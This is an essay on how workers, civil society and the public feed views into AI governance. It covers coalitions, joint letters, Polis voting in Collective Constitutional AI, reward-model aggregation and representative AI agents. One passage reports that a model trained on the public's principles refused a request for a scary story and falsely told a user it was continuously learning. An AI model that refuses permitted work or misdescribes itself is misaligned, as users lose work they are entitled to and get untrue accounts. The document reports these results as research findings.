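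The groups organise themselves, often through umbrella organisations, such as the International Trade Union Confederation for workers and the International Chamber of Commerce for business. At the UN's main annual forum on sustainable development, the groups may attend official meetings, see documents, speak and submit recommendations, but only governments make decisions.

Nine categories show more of the disagreement between groups than the two in the Advisory Forum's leadership. Farmers and scientists each have their own representative, so a dispute between them is visible. But the scale of the groups offsets this advantage. The women's group represents about four billion people, and a joint statement of a few minutes leaves little time to describe how their interests differ.

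People can also belong to several categories without fitting well into any. Mirela could come under both women and workers, but none of the nine categories was for migrants. The UN later opened the system to other stakeholders, including organisations of disabled people, but this helped only groups that were already organised enough to ask to be included.

In August 2025, the General Assembly created a separate process for AI, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and scheduled its first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Governments and other stakeholders take part, and the co-chairs summarise the discussion. A hotel worker's view in Vienna could reach that summary through her union and then the Austrian and international union confederations, but the summary has only a few pages to cover views from around the world.

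## Lobbying coalitions and joint letters

An organisation that has no seat on an advisory body, or whose umbrella organisation won't take up its concern, can seek allies and publish joint demands. Dodyk, in *An Informational Theory of Lobbying Coalitions*, notes that lobbying coalitions bring together interests that are already organised. They are therefore little use to people without an organisation, but they may help a small organisation that larger ones have ignored.

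### Losing members instead of content

An umbrella organisation has to keep the same members satisfied across dozens of issues, while a coalition can recruit groups that already support its demand. If two of twelve organisations object to a sentence in a draft, an umbrella organisation would probably cut it, but a coalition's organisers can keep it and publish with ten names. The organisers also want a long list of names, so they have a reason to soften the text before anyone objects.

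Partners in a coalition need not agree on anything beyond the issue they are lobbying on. Dwidar (2022), in *Power to the Partner*, describes how American environmental justice groups and oil industry associations jointly opposed a change to the rules on petrol containing 15% ethanol in 2018. She also describes the Coalition Against Religious Discrimination, a changing set of organisations that has come together about a dozen times since the late 1990s. Other coalitions are more permanent, such as Voces Verdes, which Latino community groups and businesses founded in 2009 to campaign for clean air, energy and water.

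The drawback of this freedom is that once a temporary coalition disbands, it has no general assembly where anyone can ask why it accepted half of what it wanted. A worker who dislikes what her union signed can complain to the union, but the coalition has no obligation to answer her.

### Writing and signing a joint letter

One or two organisations usually draft a joint letter and show it to close allies, who can still change it. The drafters then send it to a wider group with a deadline, and by then most recipients can only sign or decline. Convergence's *Winning Coalitions* lists several ways for coalitions to decide, including unanimity, a simple majority and a two-thirds majority. Members can also leave the final decision to a delegate who consults each of them.

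The organisation that drafts a joint letter chooses the subject and most of the wording, and it needs staff with time to do so. Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency* says that ECNL coordinated the April letter about the Advisory Forum, which Statewatch co-signed. *Chapter 5 Conclusion*, which ends a study of American rulemaking, reports that a small set of large organisations often mobilises others with less capacity for policy work. A small charity may be glad to sign a competent text that it could not have written, but another organisation has still chosen the subject.

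Signing takes little time, so letters also suit groups that need to respond quickly. More than 40 civil society organisations joined the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 in criticising the AI Omnibus, a package of changes to the AI Act. According to Digital Watch's *Civil society urges stronger EU AI Act protections*, they complained that the Commission had proposed it without an impact assessment or a public consultation. A letter was one of the few ways they had left to comment.

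A signature shows that an organisation accepts a text, but not which parts it cares about. Suppose ten organisations sign a letter on AI at work that makes five demands, one of them Mirela's request for explanations in the worker's own language. A migrants' charity signed only for that demand. The other nine support it but signed to get limits on surveillance. If the government grants every demand except Mirela's request, it can truthfully say it met four of the five, although the charity got nothing it signed for. If it grants only Mirela's request, the other nine will be disappointed. An official could not predict either reaction from the letter.

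A missing signature is even harder to interpret. The organisation may have disagreed, missed the deadline or never received the draft.

### Dwidar's studies of American coalitions

Coalitions should be most useful to groups that lack money and staff. Dwidar cites Strolovitch's finding that about 25% of American social and economic justice organisations employ lobbyists, compared with 54% of mainstream interest groups. Fewer than 30% have legal staff, compared with 50% of mainstream groups.

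A coalition lets organisations share the work, and Dwidar suggests it also gives them what she calls "cover". A women's organisation, for example, may want to work on a problem that mainly affects poor women but worry that its donors will consider the subject too narrow. In a coalition, it can contribute a little and show the donors that its main work continues.

Few coalitions leave membership lists, so Dwidar looked for coalitions in the comments that organisations send to American federal agencies about proposed rules. Organisations that lobby together often sign the same comment, and agencies must consider the comments before they issue a final rule. She used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that a coalition's comment shared with the final rule, and treated greater overlap as a sign of greater influence.

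*Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) applied this method to nearly 350 rules that agencies proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that combined different kinds of organisation, such as a company and a civil liberties group. They did not favour coalitions that combined Republican-leaning and Democratic-leaning groups, or coalitions dominated by business interests. Coalitions had more influence when they were larger or better resourced, and when the rule attracted little attention.

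Dwidar discussed an earlier version of the study in a 2019 Niskanen Center interview, *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*. Non-profits and advocacy groups formed coalitions most often, and businesses and unions least often. Dwidar thought that officials with thousands of comments to read took agreement between unlike organisations as a sign of credibility. She also thought coalitions of unlike organisations produced better proposals because their members contributed different information.

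*Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments from 2004 to 2014 by groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor. These groups were significantly more likely to advocate for people with overlapping disadvantages when they worked in a coalition, which suggests that coalitions can correct some of the neglect Strolovitch found. But working in a coalition did not by itself make this advocacy more influential. Influential coalitions tended to be organisationally diverse and to have money.

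A migrants' charity and a cleaners' union might therefore together bring Mirela's request to officials' attention, but still need a richer and quite different partner to get it into a rule. That partner would then have a say in the request's wording.

For her book, Dwidar built a larger dataset of 15,000 organisations that commented on 2,400 rules from 150 agencies between 2000 and 2016, working in about 2,000 coalitions. Social and economic justice groups had more influence when they collaborated, and they benefited more from collaborating than mainstream groups did. Whether a coalition was diverse at all mattered more than how diverse it was. A coalition of charities might therefore gain more from adding its first business partner than from then adding several other kinds of ally.

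Shared wording is an imperfect measure of influence. If a coalition persuades an agency to delete a clause, its success leaves no matching words in the final rule. An agency might also copy a coalition's wording on a minor point while rejecting its main demand. Dwidar did address another problem, that comments often quote the proposed rule, by removing these quotations by hand from about 225 comments. The new scores correlated with the old ones at about 0.92.

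It is also hard to show that the coalitions caused the influence, because organisations may be more willing to join them when they expect to win. Several older studies that Dwidar cites found either no relationship between coalitions and policy success or a negative one.

### When diversity helps in Europe

*When Diversity Works* (Junk, 2019) examined whether 122 lobbying coalitions got the policies they wanted on 50 political issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions had significantly more success than less diverse ones on issues that many advocates were working on, but less success on issues that attracted little lobbying.

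Junk's explanation is that policymakers worry more about a backlash when many groups are watching, so evidence of broad support matters more to them. Competition also gives diverse partners a stronger reason to overcome their differences. On an issue that attracts little attention, they still have to agree with one another but gain less from doing so.

This seems to conflict with Dwidar's finding that coalitions had more influence on rules that attracted little attention, but her result was about coalitions in general, while Junk's was about whether diversity helps them. The settings and measures also differ, since Dwidar compared the wording of technical rules and Junk compared policy outcomes with what coalitions wanted.

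If Junk's pattern holds for AI, broad coalitions should do best on subjects that are already in the news. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has a broad coalition of supporters, including the American Federation of Teachers, the performers' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems. That range could impress a legislator deciding whether to restrict AI companions. It would probably help less with a clause on how long an employer must keep a system's logs, where a few unions that know exactly what they need might do better.

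### How large companies multiply their channels

A large technology company can lobby under its own name and also join any number of coalitions and associations. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl added up the digital industry's declarations in the EU Transparency Register and found that 733 companies and associations together spent about €151 million a year on lobbying. Ten companies accounted for roughly a third of this. Meta alone declared about €10 million, more than twice the €4.2 million that the four Annex III organisations receive from the EU each year, although those grants are for work on standards and not for lobbying in general.

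One company can lobby through several channels. Apple lobbies the EU directly and belongs to two trade associations, DIGITALEUROPE and the Computer & Communications Industry Association. In September 2022 Bloomberg reported that Apple also provided more than half the funding of ACT | The App Association, which presents itself as a voice for thousands of small app developers, and ACT confirmed this. Former employees told Bloomberg that the true share was much higher and that Apple, which was not a member, had a dominant role in shaping ACT's positions. ACT replied that it was not beholden to Apple.

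The dispute was about how much control Apple should have over its app store, not about AI. ACT defended positions close to Apple's, while some developers wanted legislators to loosen Apple's control. The funding makes ACT's agreement with Apple weak evidence of what small developers want. It does not prove that ACT misrepresented its members, because a small developer may well benefit from a store that customers trust. A rival group, the Coalition for App Fairness, also claimed to speak for developers. Its founders included Spotify and Epic Games, which were in dispute with Apple. Small developers could choose between the two groups, but large companies had helped fund or set up both.

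Many small firms can realistically reach policymakers in Brussels only through a national association and then an umbrella organisation such as SMEunited. If either body drops a firm's concern, the firm has no lobbyist of its own to raise it again. A large company, by contrast, can send officials its original position if its trade association weakens it.

Large companies also use joint letters. In August 2026 OpenAI and more than 100 others, including Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, Visa and Mastercard, signed a letter warning that little time was left to prepare for cyberattacks using AI. They wanted AI developers to give hospitals and infrastructure providers their best models, and governments to help coordinate and fund cyberdefence, according to The Irish Times' *Tech giants warn that window to defend against AI attacks is narrowing* (2026). A letter can be a small charity's whole campaign,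 but these companies could also raise the same points in private meetings.

Companies and business groups are also more likely to speak when governments discuss AI in public. *At Ireland’s AI Summit, Tech Industry Dominates as Civil Society Sits Out* (Carolan, 2026) examined the official agenda for a summit in Dublin in October 2026. Executives from companies or business groups had 37 of the 45 speaking slots, and civil society organisations had none. A panel on health had speakers from four companies but none from a patients' group. After Irish unions complained in public, the organisers gave one trade unionist a ten-minute slot to share with an employers' group.

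### Three letters with different demands

Between late September and early December 2026, three groups published joint texts on how governments should deal with AI. Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026) reproduces a statement demanding an immediate halt to frontier AI, which the signatories define as advanced or autonomous models that could cause severe or widespread harm. Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium* gives the approximate number of supporters.

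The Association for Progressive Communications' *MAP-AI Open Letter* summarises a letter from a project on participation in AI governance. A research centre in Delhi runs the project with the Global Network Initiative, whose members include technology companies and human rights groups. In Britain, Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026) followed a parliamentary committee's report on AI and human rights. The government had not responded to the report by the November deadline.

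| | Moratorium statement | MAP-AI letter | UK human rights letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 29 September | 2 October | 1 December |
| Addressed to | Governments, AI companies and investors | Governments, companies and the UN | The prime minister |
| Signatories | More than 60 organisations and experts | 80 organisations and experts at first, 84 by November | Leaders or senior staff of ten organisations |
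| Main demand | Stop developing, deploying and selling frontier AI until five conditions are met | Base AI rules on international human rights law and make them through open processes | Introduce an AI bill based on human rights |
| International action | A binding agreement | Several linked initiatives instead of one comprehensive treaty and a single regulator | Ratify the Council of Europe's existing convention on AI |
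| What remained general | How to tell which models are dangerous enough to count | Which issues countries should agree on first | Which technologies to prohibit |

The moratorium statement is the most drastic of the three and in some ways the most detailed. Its conditions include independent certification before release, publication of failed safety tests, and criminal liability for executives. But the ban depends on a model's "potential to cause severe or widespread harm", and the signatories do not explain how a regulator would measure this, so a developer could accept the ban in principle but deny that it applied to its own model.

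The MAP-AI signatories, most of whom are based outside Europe and North America, wanted long-documented harms such as discrimination, surveillance and the exploitation of data workers to stay on the agenda. The letter also shows how the choice of drafter can affect a joint text. It recommends that AI companies follow UN and OECD guidelines on responsible business and the GNI Principles, which belong to one of the two organisations that run the project. The signatories may all think highly of those principles, but a different drafter might not have thought to include them.

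The British signatories wanted Parliament to prohibit AI technologies "fundamentally incompatible with human rights", but their list of demands did not name any. One signatory, Big Brother Watch, has campaigned for years for a ban on live facial recognition. The joint text does not include that demand, although it links to the group's work on facial recognition in shops as an example of harm. A minister could promise to prohibit incompatible technologies and still let the police use live facial recognition in the street.

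An umbrella organisation that included all these signatories would have struggled to say anything about a treaty. Because the groups wrote separately, officials can see that they disagree about whether the world needs a new binding agreement, even though they all invoke human rights. Officials can also exploit the disagreement by quoting whichever letter suits them.

Pielemeier (2026), who directs GNI, is more worried about the lack of coordination. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* compares the MAP-AI letter with three others from 2026, two on independent testing of AI systems and one by employees of AI companies. All four groups of signatories wanted independent oversight and were concerned about the speed of AI development. However, few people or organisations signed more than one letter, and the groups' priorities differed. Four letters with a common demand may have less effect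 than one signed by everyone, though a single letter might have contained little beyond that demand.

### What signatories added in their own words

The letter by company employees, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), can be compared with some of its signatories' own views. The 1,386 employees asked only that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or specify when anyone should.

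Some signatories added comments on the same page. One thought the plan would work only if it was international, and warned that a bad implementation could make things worse. Another pointed out that AI agents could already find and exploit weaknesses in real software, which might allow large-scale cyberattacks. The joint statement covers the need for international action, but mentions neither the danger of bad implementation nor cyberattacks.

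Publishing signatories' comments beside the statement is an easy way to keep information that signatures alone don't convey. The organisers did not have to get more than a thousand people to agree on every risk, and readers can still find out what worried some of them. The comments aren't a representative sample, though, because signatories chose whether to write one.

### Access Now leaves the Partnership on AI

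A group loses little by declining to sign a letter, but leaving a standing organisation can mean giving up meetings, contacts and information. In October 2020 Access Now, an international digital rights organisation, resigned from the Partnership on AI after about a year as a member. Large technology companies had founded the Partnership in 2016 to discuss AI with outsiders. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them non-profit, civic or human rights groups, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020).

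Access Now wrote in its resignation letter that civil society had an increasingly small role in the Partnership on AI. It had joined in the hope of influencing companies, but had not seen the Partnership change their attitudes or get them to consult civil society regularly. Access Now also wanted an outright ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance, but members' views were so far apart that it did not expect the Partnership ever to support one.

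The Partnership had published an educational guide to facial recognition but taken no position on whether anyone should use the technology. Its members included Amazon and Microsoft, which sold it, and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Amnesty International and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which had led or supported bans. Non-profits were in the majority, but that was not enough for the Partnership to take a position.

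Terah Lyons, the Partnership's executive director, replied that changing how an industry behaves takes a long time, and that the Partnership's programmes had been running for only two years. She said companies had already made some incremental changes, such as Facebook and Microsoft taking part in a contest to detect faked videos. On facial recognition, she said the Partnership decided case by case where it could be most useful, and that it also tried to keep debates well informed and help its members talk to one another directly.

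Lyons's defence is reasonable for a forum, since people who disagree can learn from each other without taking a joint position. It is less convincing as an answer to Access Now's complaint about influence, because she declined to name the companies behind some of her other examples of progress. VentureBeat also noted that the Partnership rarely revealed which members had contributed to its policy papers. The ACLU and the others that stayed could still campaign for bans elsewhere, but anyone reading only the Partnership's guide would not have learned that several of its members wanted one.

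## Asking individuals directly: public deliberation, AI constitutions and feedback data

A company or government that wants to know what Mirela thinks could ask her directly. Her sentence would then reach them without a secretariat shortening it or a larger member keeping it off the agenda. Developers already ask individuals about AI through votes on principles, group discussions and comparisons of chatbot answers. But somebody still has to choose whom to ask and combine their answers, so some of the loss may remain even without the organisations.

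### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The best-documented attempt dates from 2023, when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that runs experiments in public input on technology. Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI* how they collected principles from the public and trained a model on them. In their method, Constitutional AI, a model compares possible answers using written instructions, such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and those comparisons then guide its training.

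A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population by age, gender, income and region. Its tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers also screened out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI, because pilots without this test had drawn more spam. Only 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT in March 2023, so the test may have excluded many people. Someone like Mirela could easily fail it, since software can score workers who have never read about chatbots.

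Participants used Polis, an online tool that shows one short statement at a time and lets people agree, disagree or pass. The researchers wrote the first 21 statements, basing seven of them on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 per person.

| Stage | What remained | Who decided |
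|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1,127 statements | Participants |
| Moderation | 275 statements | Researchers |
| Selection | 95 separate ideas | A formula, with a cut-off that the researchers chose |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | Researchers |

The researchers removed about three-quarters of the statements during moderation. Most of the grounds for removal, such as duplication, nonsense and abuse, were uncontroversial, but relevance took more judgement. For example, they removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because their chatbot couldn't report anything. That was sensible in 2023, but AI agents can now send emails, so the same request might count as relevant today.

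Other organisers who use Polis also reject many statements. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations on many subjects. In the 112 that he could classify by type, organisers approved 38% of the statements that participants submitted, rejected 45% and left the rest undecided. Participants passed on the rejected statements more often than on similar ones but did not disagree with them significantly more, so many may have been unclear rather than unpopular. Polis does not tell people whether the organisers accepted their statement, whereas a union whose sentence disappears from a draft can ask the secretariat about it.

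### How Polis groups voters and scores agreement

Huang and colleagues chose among the 275 statements using a score that depends on how Polis divides people into groups. Polis starts with a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Most cells are empty because few people vote on everything. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, explains that Polis fills each empty cell with the average vote on that statement. Polis then reduces the table to a two-dimensional map on which people who voted alike are close together, and a clustering algorithm divides them into groups.

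Someone who has voted on 10 of 100 statements will therefore look average on the other 90. Grossi also points out that clustering can leave some people far from the centre of their own group. A few migrant workers with unusual requests might not form their own group, and Polis would count them in the nearest larger one.

The score is called group-aware consensus. For a statement s and groups numbered 1 to k, it is

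GAC(s) = P₁(s) × P₂(s) × … × Pₖ(s)

where each P is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. The score is 1 if everyone in every group agrees, and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. In this exercise there were two groups, of 708 and 386 people. (These add up to 1,094, which is 92 more than the stated sample.) A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to enter the constitution.

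In an invented example, group A has 800 members and group B has 200, most of whom are migrants.

| Statement | Group A agrees | Group B agrees | Everyone | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be polite | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |
| The AI should answer in the user's own language | 65% | 98% | 72% | 0.64 |
| The AI should correct the user's grammar | 90% | 15% | 75% | 0.14 |

Only the statement about politeness passes. The formula protects group B from having its grammar corrected, although three-quarters of all participants want that. But it also excludes the request that matters most to group B, because group A supports it only weakly, even though a majority in each group agrees with it. With a cut-off of 0.723, no statement can pass unless at least 72.3% of every group agrees, however much one group wants it. A procedure that selected statements in proportion to their supporters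 would treat group B's request differently.

In the example, each group can block a statement but cannot get one adopted by itself. This suggests that the process is closer to an umbrella organisation's search for consensus than to the "kind of rule by the majority" described in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026). The constitution likewise left out two of the real statements because neither had enough support across the groups. One was that the AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, and the other was that it should put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare.

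The number of groups also affects the scores, since each group adds another factor to the product. If 86% of every group supports a statement, it scores 0.74 with two groups but 0.47 with five. Polis reports between two and five groups, and about three-quarters of the conversations Gelauff studied ended with two. When he recalculated the groups from the final votes, he got a different number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations, because Polis builds each new grouping on the previous one as votes arrive. In the constitution experiment, more groups would also have lowered the cut-off, since the researchers wanted a fixed number of ideas. Statements with uneven support would still have moved down the ranking.

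Huang and colleagues concluded that participants largely agreed about how chatbots should behave. The format, in which people vote on statements, may explain part of this agreement. In Gelauff's conversations, which covered many subjects besides AI, 82% of statements with at least ten votes drew more agreement than disagreement. People can easily agree that a chatbot should be honest when the statement does not mention the possible drawbacks of honesty.

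### From votes to a trained model

The researchers merged statements that repeated an idea, so that the number of people who submitted it would not affect its weight. Three statements about disabled users became one principle. Two others, that AI should be "easily understandable" and should give "clear and concise answers", also became one. This was fair to ideas that only one person had thought of, but it discarded a sign of how much people cared. The researchers acknowledge that some principles probably mattered more to people than others, and that they did not weight the principles.

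The researchers chose 95 ideas to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, so that they could compare the two. The median score was 0.70, so at least half of the 275 statements were left out. A longer constitution would have included some of them.

The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and included a principle about being understanding of and adaptable to people with disabilities. Anthropic's version had three principles about avoiding offence to non-Western people and one about people from poorer or less industrialised countries. It also mentioned discrimination by language and national origin. The public's version contained none of this, even though the researchers had put a statement about non-Western perspectives to the vote. A rule in favour of "marginalized communities" was also on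 the initial list but not in the final text.

It would be useful to know whether the people affected voted for these statements and lost. The researchers chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy and partly to avoid claiming to speak for particular groups. Those are good reasons, but without that breakdown, nobody can run the kind of test that Strolovitch applied to American advocacy organisations.

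To see what difference the public's principles made, the researchers trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and mathematics. In a test of whether a model falls back on stereotypes when a question is ambiguous, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories, and the improvement was particularly large for disability. People who chatted with both models found them equally helpful and slightly preferred Anthropic's version on harmlessness.

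The public's model was also two to three percentage points worse at reflecting Americans' political opinions, across the political spectrum. The researchers think this is because it more often declined to give opinions. Americans may well want a chatbot not to express political opinions, so a model can follow people's rules without reflecting their views.

Some of the public's rules had effects that voters may not have intended. One principle was "Choose the response that is least scary", and the model refused a request for a very scary story about death. Another principle favoured answers that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". The model told a user that it was continuously learning, whereas the other model correctly said that it could not. Participants had voted on general statements without seeing how a model might apply them, and the researchers suggest showing people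 examples in future.

The researchers had no direct measure of how well either model followed its constitution, so they could not trace votes through to the model's behaviour. The exercise also had only a modest recorded effect on Anthropic's products. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from this research, on respect for disability rights.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic did next

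In August 2025 OpenAI published the results of asking more than 1,000 people worldwide how its models should behave. It compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that sets out the behaviour it wants. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that people largely agreed with the document and that the company made changes where they did not. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) puts agreement at 80% and says that participants came originally from more than 50 countries.

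This went further than Anthropic's experiment because it was international and changed a document that OpenAI uses for its products. But average agreement of 80% can hide a group that disagrees with almost everything. If 5% of participants rejected the Model Spec on every question, the average would still be 80% as long as everybody else agreed about 84% of the time. OpenAI also chose the questions and decided which disagreements to act on. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is investing in collective alignment and similar ways of collecting public feedback.

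Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. The company said it had sought feedback from outside experts and earlier Claude models, but it did not announce another public vote. The document explains Anthropic's reasoning at length, and experts can criticise an argument in a way that people voting on one-line statements cannot. But whoever picks the experts also decides which perspectives the company hears.

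### Discussion instead of voting

Polis users never discuss the statements with each other, whereas participants in a public deliberation have to give reasons and respond to other people's. In March 2024 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs held an online deliberation about AI and the integrity of information, at a time when scammers were using faked videos of celebrities in adverts. The ministry sent text messages to 200,000 people and selected a group of volunteers who resembled the population. The small-group discussions had 447 participants, or about one for every 450 messages sent.

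Most attrition in an exercise like this happens before the discussion starts. Organisers can correct for age or region when they select from the volunteers, but they cannot easily correct for whatever makes a person ignore an official text message. People who distrust the government or cannot spare the time may have different views from those who reply, even if they are the same age and live in the same town.

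This deliberation may have influenced a decision more than most do. Participants supported making platforms verify who was paying for adverts, and in July 2024 the legislature passed an anti-fraud law that required large platforms to do so. But scam adverts were already a political problem, so the legislature might have acted anyway. The participants also had a ministry that wanted an answer and was ready to act on it, whereas umbrella organisations often spend years looking for one.

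### Why pooled comparisons favour compromises

Far more of the individual input into AI models comes from preference data, usually raters' choices between two answers to the same prompt. The developer uses these choices to fit a reward model, which gives every answer a score, and trains the chatbot to produce answers with high scores. Under the usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores:

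P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The formula gives each answer a single score for all raters, so it treats disagreement between them as random error. If raters want different things, the developer is combining their preferences without having chosen a voting rule. Halpern and colleagues explain that the rule is, in effect, the Borda count.

Suppose five people rank three answers. Three rank A first, B second and C third, and the other two rank B first, C second and A third. A Borda count gives two points for a first place and one for a second. A gets 6 points, B gets 7 and C gets 2, so B wins even though most people ranked A first.

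Comparisons lead to the same result:

| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Answer B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Answer C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model fits best when each answer's predicted average equals its real average. A higher score always means a higher predicted average, so the fitted model must rank the answers in the order of the last column, which is also their Borda order. In this example, it would predict that people prefer B to A about 58% of the time, but 60% actually prefer A.

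This proof assumes that raters compare every pair of answers equally often and that the reward model can give any answer any score. In practice, developers have comparisons for only a tiny share of possible answers and must generalise from them, so their reward models only approximate a Borda count.

The Borda count's choice, B, may be fairer for a chatbot that all five people have to share, because two of them like A least and nobody likes B least. But a Borda count tends to favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike. Like ordinary votes, comparisons also ignore how strongly people feel.

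The result depends on which answers the raters see. Without C, A would have beaten B by three votes to two, so including C changes the winner even though it is nobody's first choice. A chatbot usually generates the answers that raters compare, and it may produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues show that near-copies can change the scores of other answers even though they add almost no information about what people want.

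Many developers take a majority vote on each pair of answers before fitting the reward model. The model then ranks answers by how many of these majority votes they win, and A comes first. Because the developer discards the two dissenting votes before training, a 3–2 split gives the reward model the same data as a unanimous choice.

### What a choice between two answers leaves out

No voting rule can recover what raters had no way to express. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, studied what people ask for in their own words. They used PRISM, an existing dataset in which 1,500 English-speaking online workers in 75 countries wrote a few sentences, 40 words on average, about how an AI model should behave.

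One researcher read all the answers and used an adapted list of human values to record which values each person wanted or rejected. A second researcher independently did the same for a tenth of the answers. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.49 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern.

Truthfulness was the most common request, from 49% of people, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted verified facts, some expert consensus, and some wanted the model to include unpopular views that experts might reject. A reward model could learn that people prefer "truthful" answers without learning which of these to provide. The researchers cite a similar result from the Global AI Dialogues, in which members of the public in Nigeria, Germany and Japan all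 wanted AI in education to be accessible. Nigerians meant the quality of its answers, while Germans and Japanese meant that it should adapt to the individual.

People wanted opposite things on some values. Of those who mentioned whether a model should seem human, 57% wanted it to, 33% did not, and the rest had mixed feelings. Of those who mentioned safety restrictions, 65% were in favour and 23% were against. Some of these conflicts would disappear if the model could follow conditions. One person wrote that AI "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked", a rule that would suit many people on both sides but that a rater cannot express by picking between a warm answer and a neutral one.

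Raters can also choose against their own stated wishes. The researchers checked 50 of the dataset's conversations between people and AI models. Twelve included factual claims, and nine of those contained an error. In two cases, the user picked the answer with the most mistakes. Current models are more accurate than the ones in these conversations, but a rater who does not spot an error may still reward it.

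The study does not prove that preference data fail to capture what people want, since the researchers did not train a model on either kind of input. People who did not mention politeness may have taken it for granted. The researchers also found some differences between groups. For example, men were about 12 percentage points less likely to ask for a helpful and friendly model. The researchers had no prior hypothesis, so this finding needs confirmation. If it holds, a developer whose raters are mostly men would unintentionally build a less friendly chatbot.

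### AI agents that speak for people

Written answers keep more detail, but nobody can read a million of them closely or ask each writer what they meant. One solution could be to give each person an AI agent that asks what they want and then argues for it. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*.

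The agent interviews a person briefly about a subject such as AI and privacy. It asks how they would divide a budget among four priorities, then asks two follow-up questions. It then joins four other agents in a discussion where each sends one message per round. A separate AI system drafts the group's budget and revises it as the discussion continues. The agents resemble a temporary umbrella organisation, with the drafting system as its secretariat, except that each agent represents one person.

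The researchers first tried it with simulated people. They measured each agent's influence by how close the final budget was to the one its person wanted. For example, if someone wants to split the money 40/30/20/10 and the group splits it equally, the shares differ by 15, 5, 5 and 15 points, which add up to 40. The similarity is 100 minus half that total, or 80.

In 6,000 discussions between agents built on Google's Gemini models, the average similarity between people's wishes and the budget their agent's group produced was 75.0. It was 68.8 for budgets from groups in which they had no agent, so having an agent added about six points. Instructing the agent to write 100-word messages instead of 5-word ones added about three more, as did making it as uncooperative as possible. Agents that stated exact figures or spoke later in each round also did better. People who know how to instruct an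 agent would have an advantage, much as member organisations with more staff do in an umbrella organisation.

When the agents wrote rules in words instead of dividing money, all 1,000 discussions ended in agreement at the earliest possible round. Of the resulting policies, 916 required human approval for some actions by groups of AI agents, but only 35 protected an agent that reported a problem. The simulated people were happy with the policies and found the rule they most wanted in 90% of cases. But they also found it in 69% of the policies from other groups' discussions. Apparently everyone wanted many of the same things, so this was an easy test of whether agents preserve unusual requests.

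The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, each of whom tried three procedures. They took part in a discussion themselves, sent an agent to one, and gave their views to a single AI system that wrote the policy. On a ten-point scale, they rated taking part 7.6 on average, sending an agent 6.9 and the single system 6.1. They rated taking part and sending an agent about equally fair.

According to the paper's summary, agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single system and direct participation. That figure comes from a questionnaire after each procedure. The effect sizes imply about 58% when people compared all three procedures at the end, and about 40% for their ratings during the discussions. Even in direct participation, people talked to four AI agents. When the researchers asked people to compare an agent with a discussion among humans, which none of them had tried in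 the study, opinions were evenly divided.

The researchers measured accuracy in the human study by asking people whether their agent had represented them accurately. Most thought it had, and that it had said nothing they would not have said. Their answers explained almost none of the gap in satisfaction, so people seem to value taking part for reasons other than accuracy. People also changed their own budgets slightly more when they took part themselves (15.4 percentage points on average) than when an agent did (13.9).

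People who had used AI less or disliked it were less satisfied with all three procedures. The preference for speaking for oneself was stronger among people who did not think of their agent as human-like and among those whose agent was more cooperative. One person felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". Gender and ethnicity made little difference, but the study covered only Americans who take online surveys. Mirela might get on well with an agent that speaks Romanian, but she might not trust one that works for the company whose rules she wants to change.

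### What individuals cannot do alone

The great advantage of asking individuals is that they don't have to organise first. Recruiting participants and making it easy to take part removes most of Olson's free-rider problem. For example, the developer of an AI companion could survey a random sample of its users, even though they have no association that represents them.

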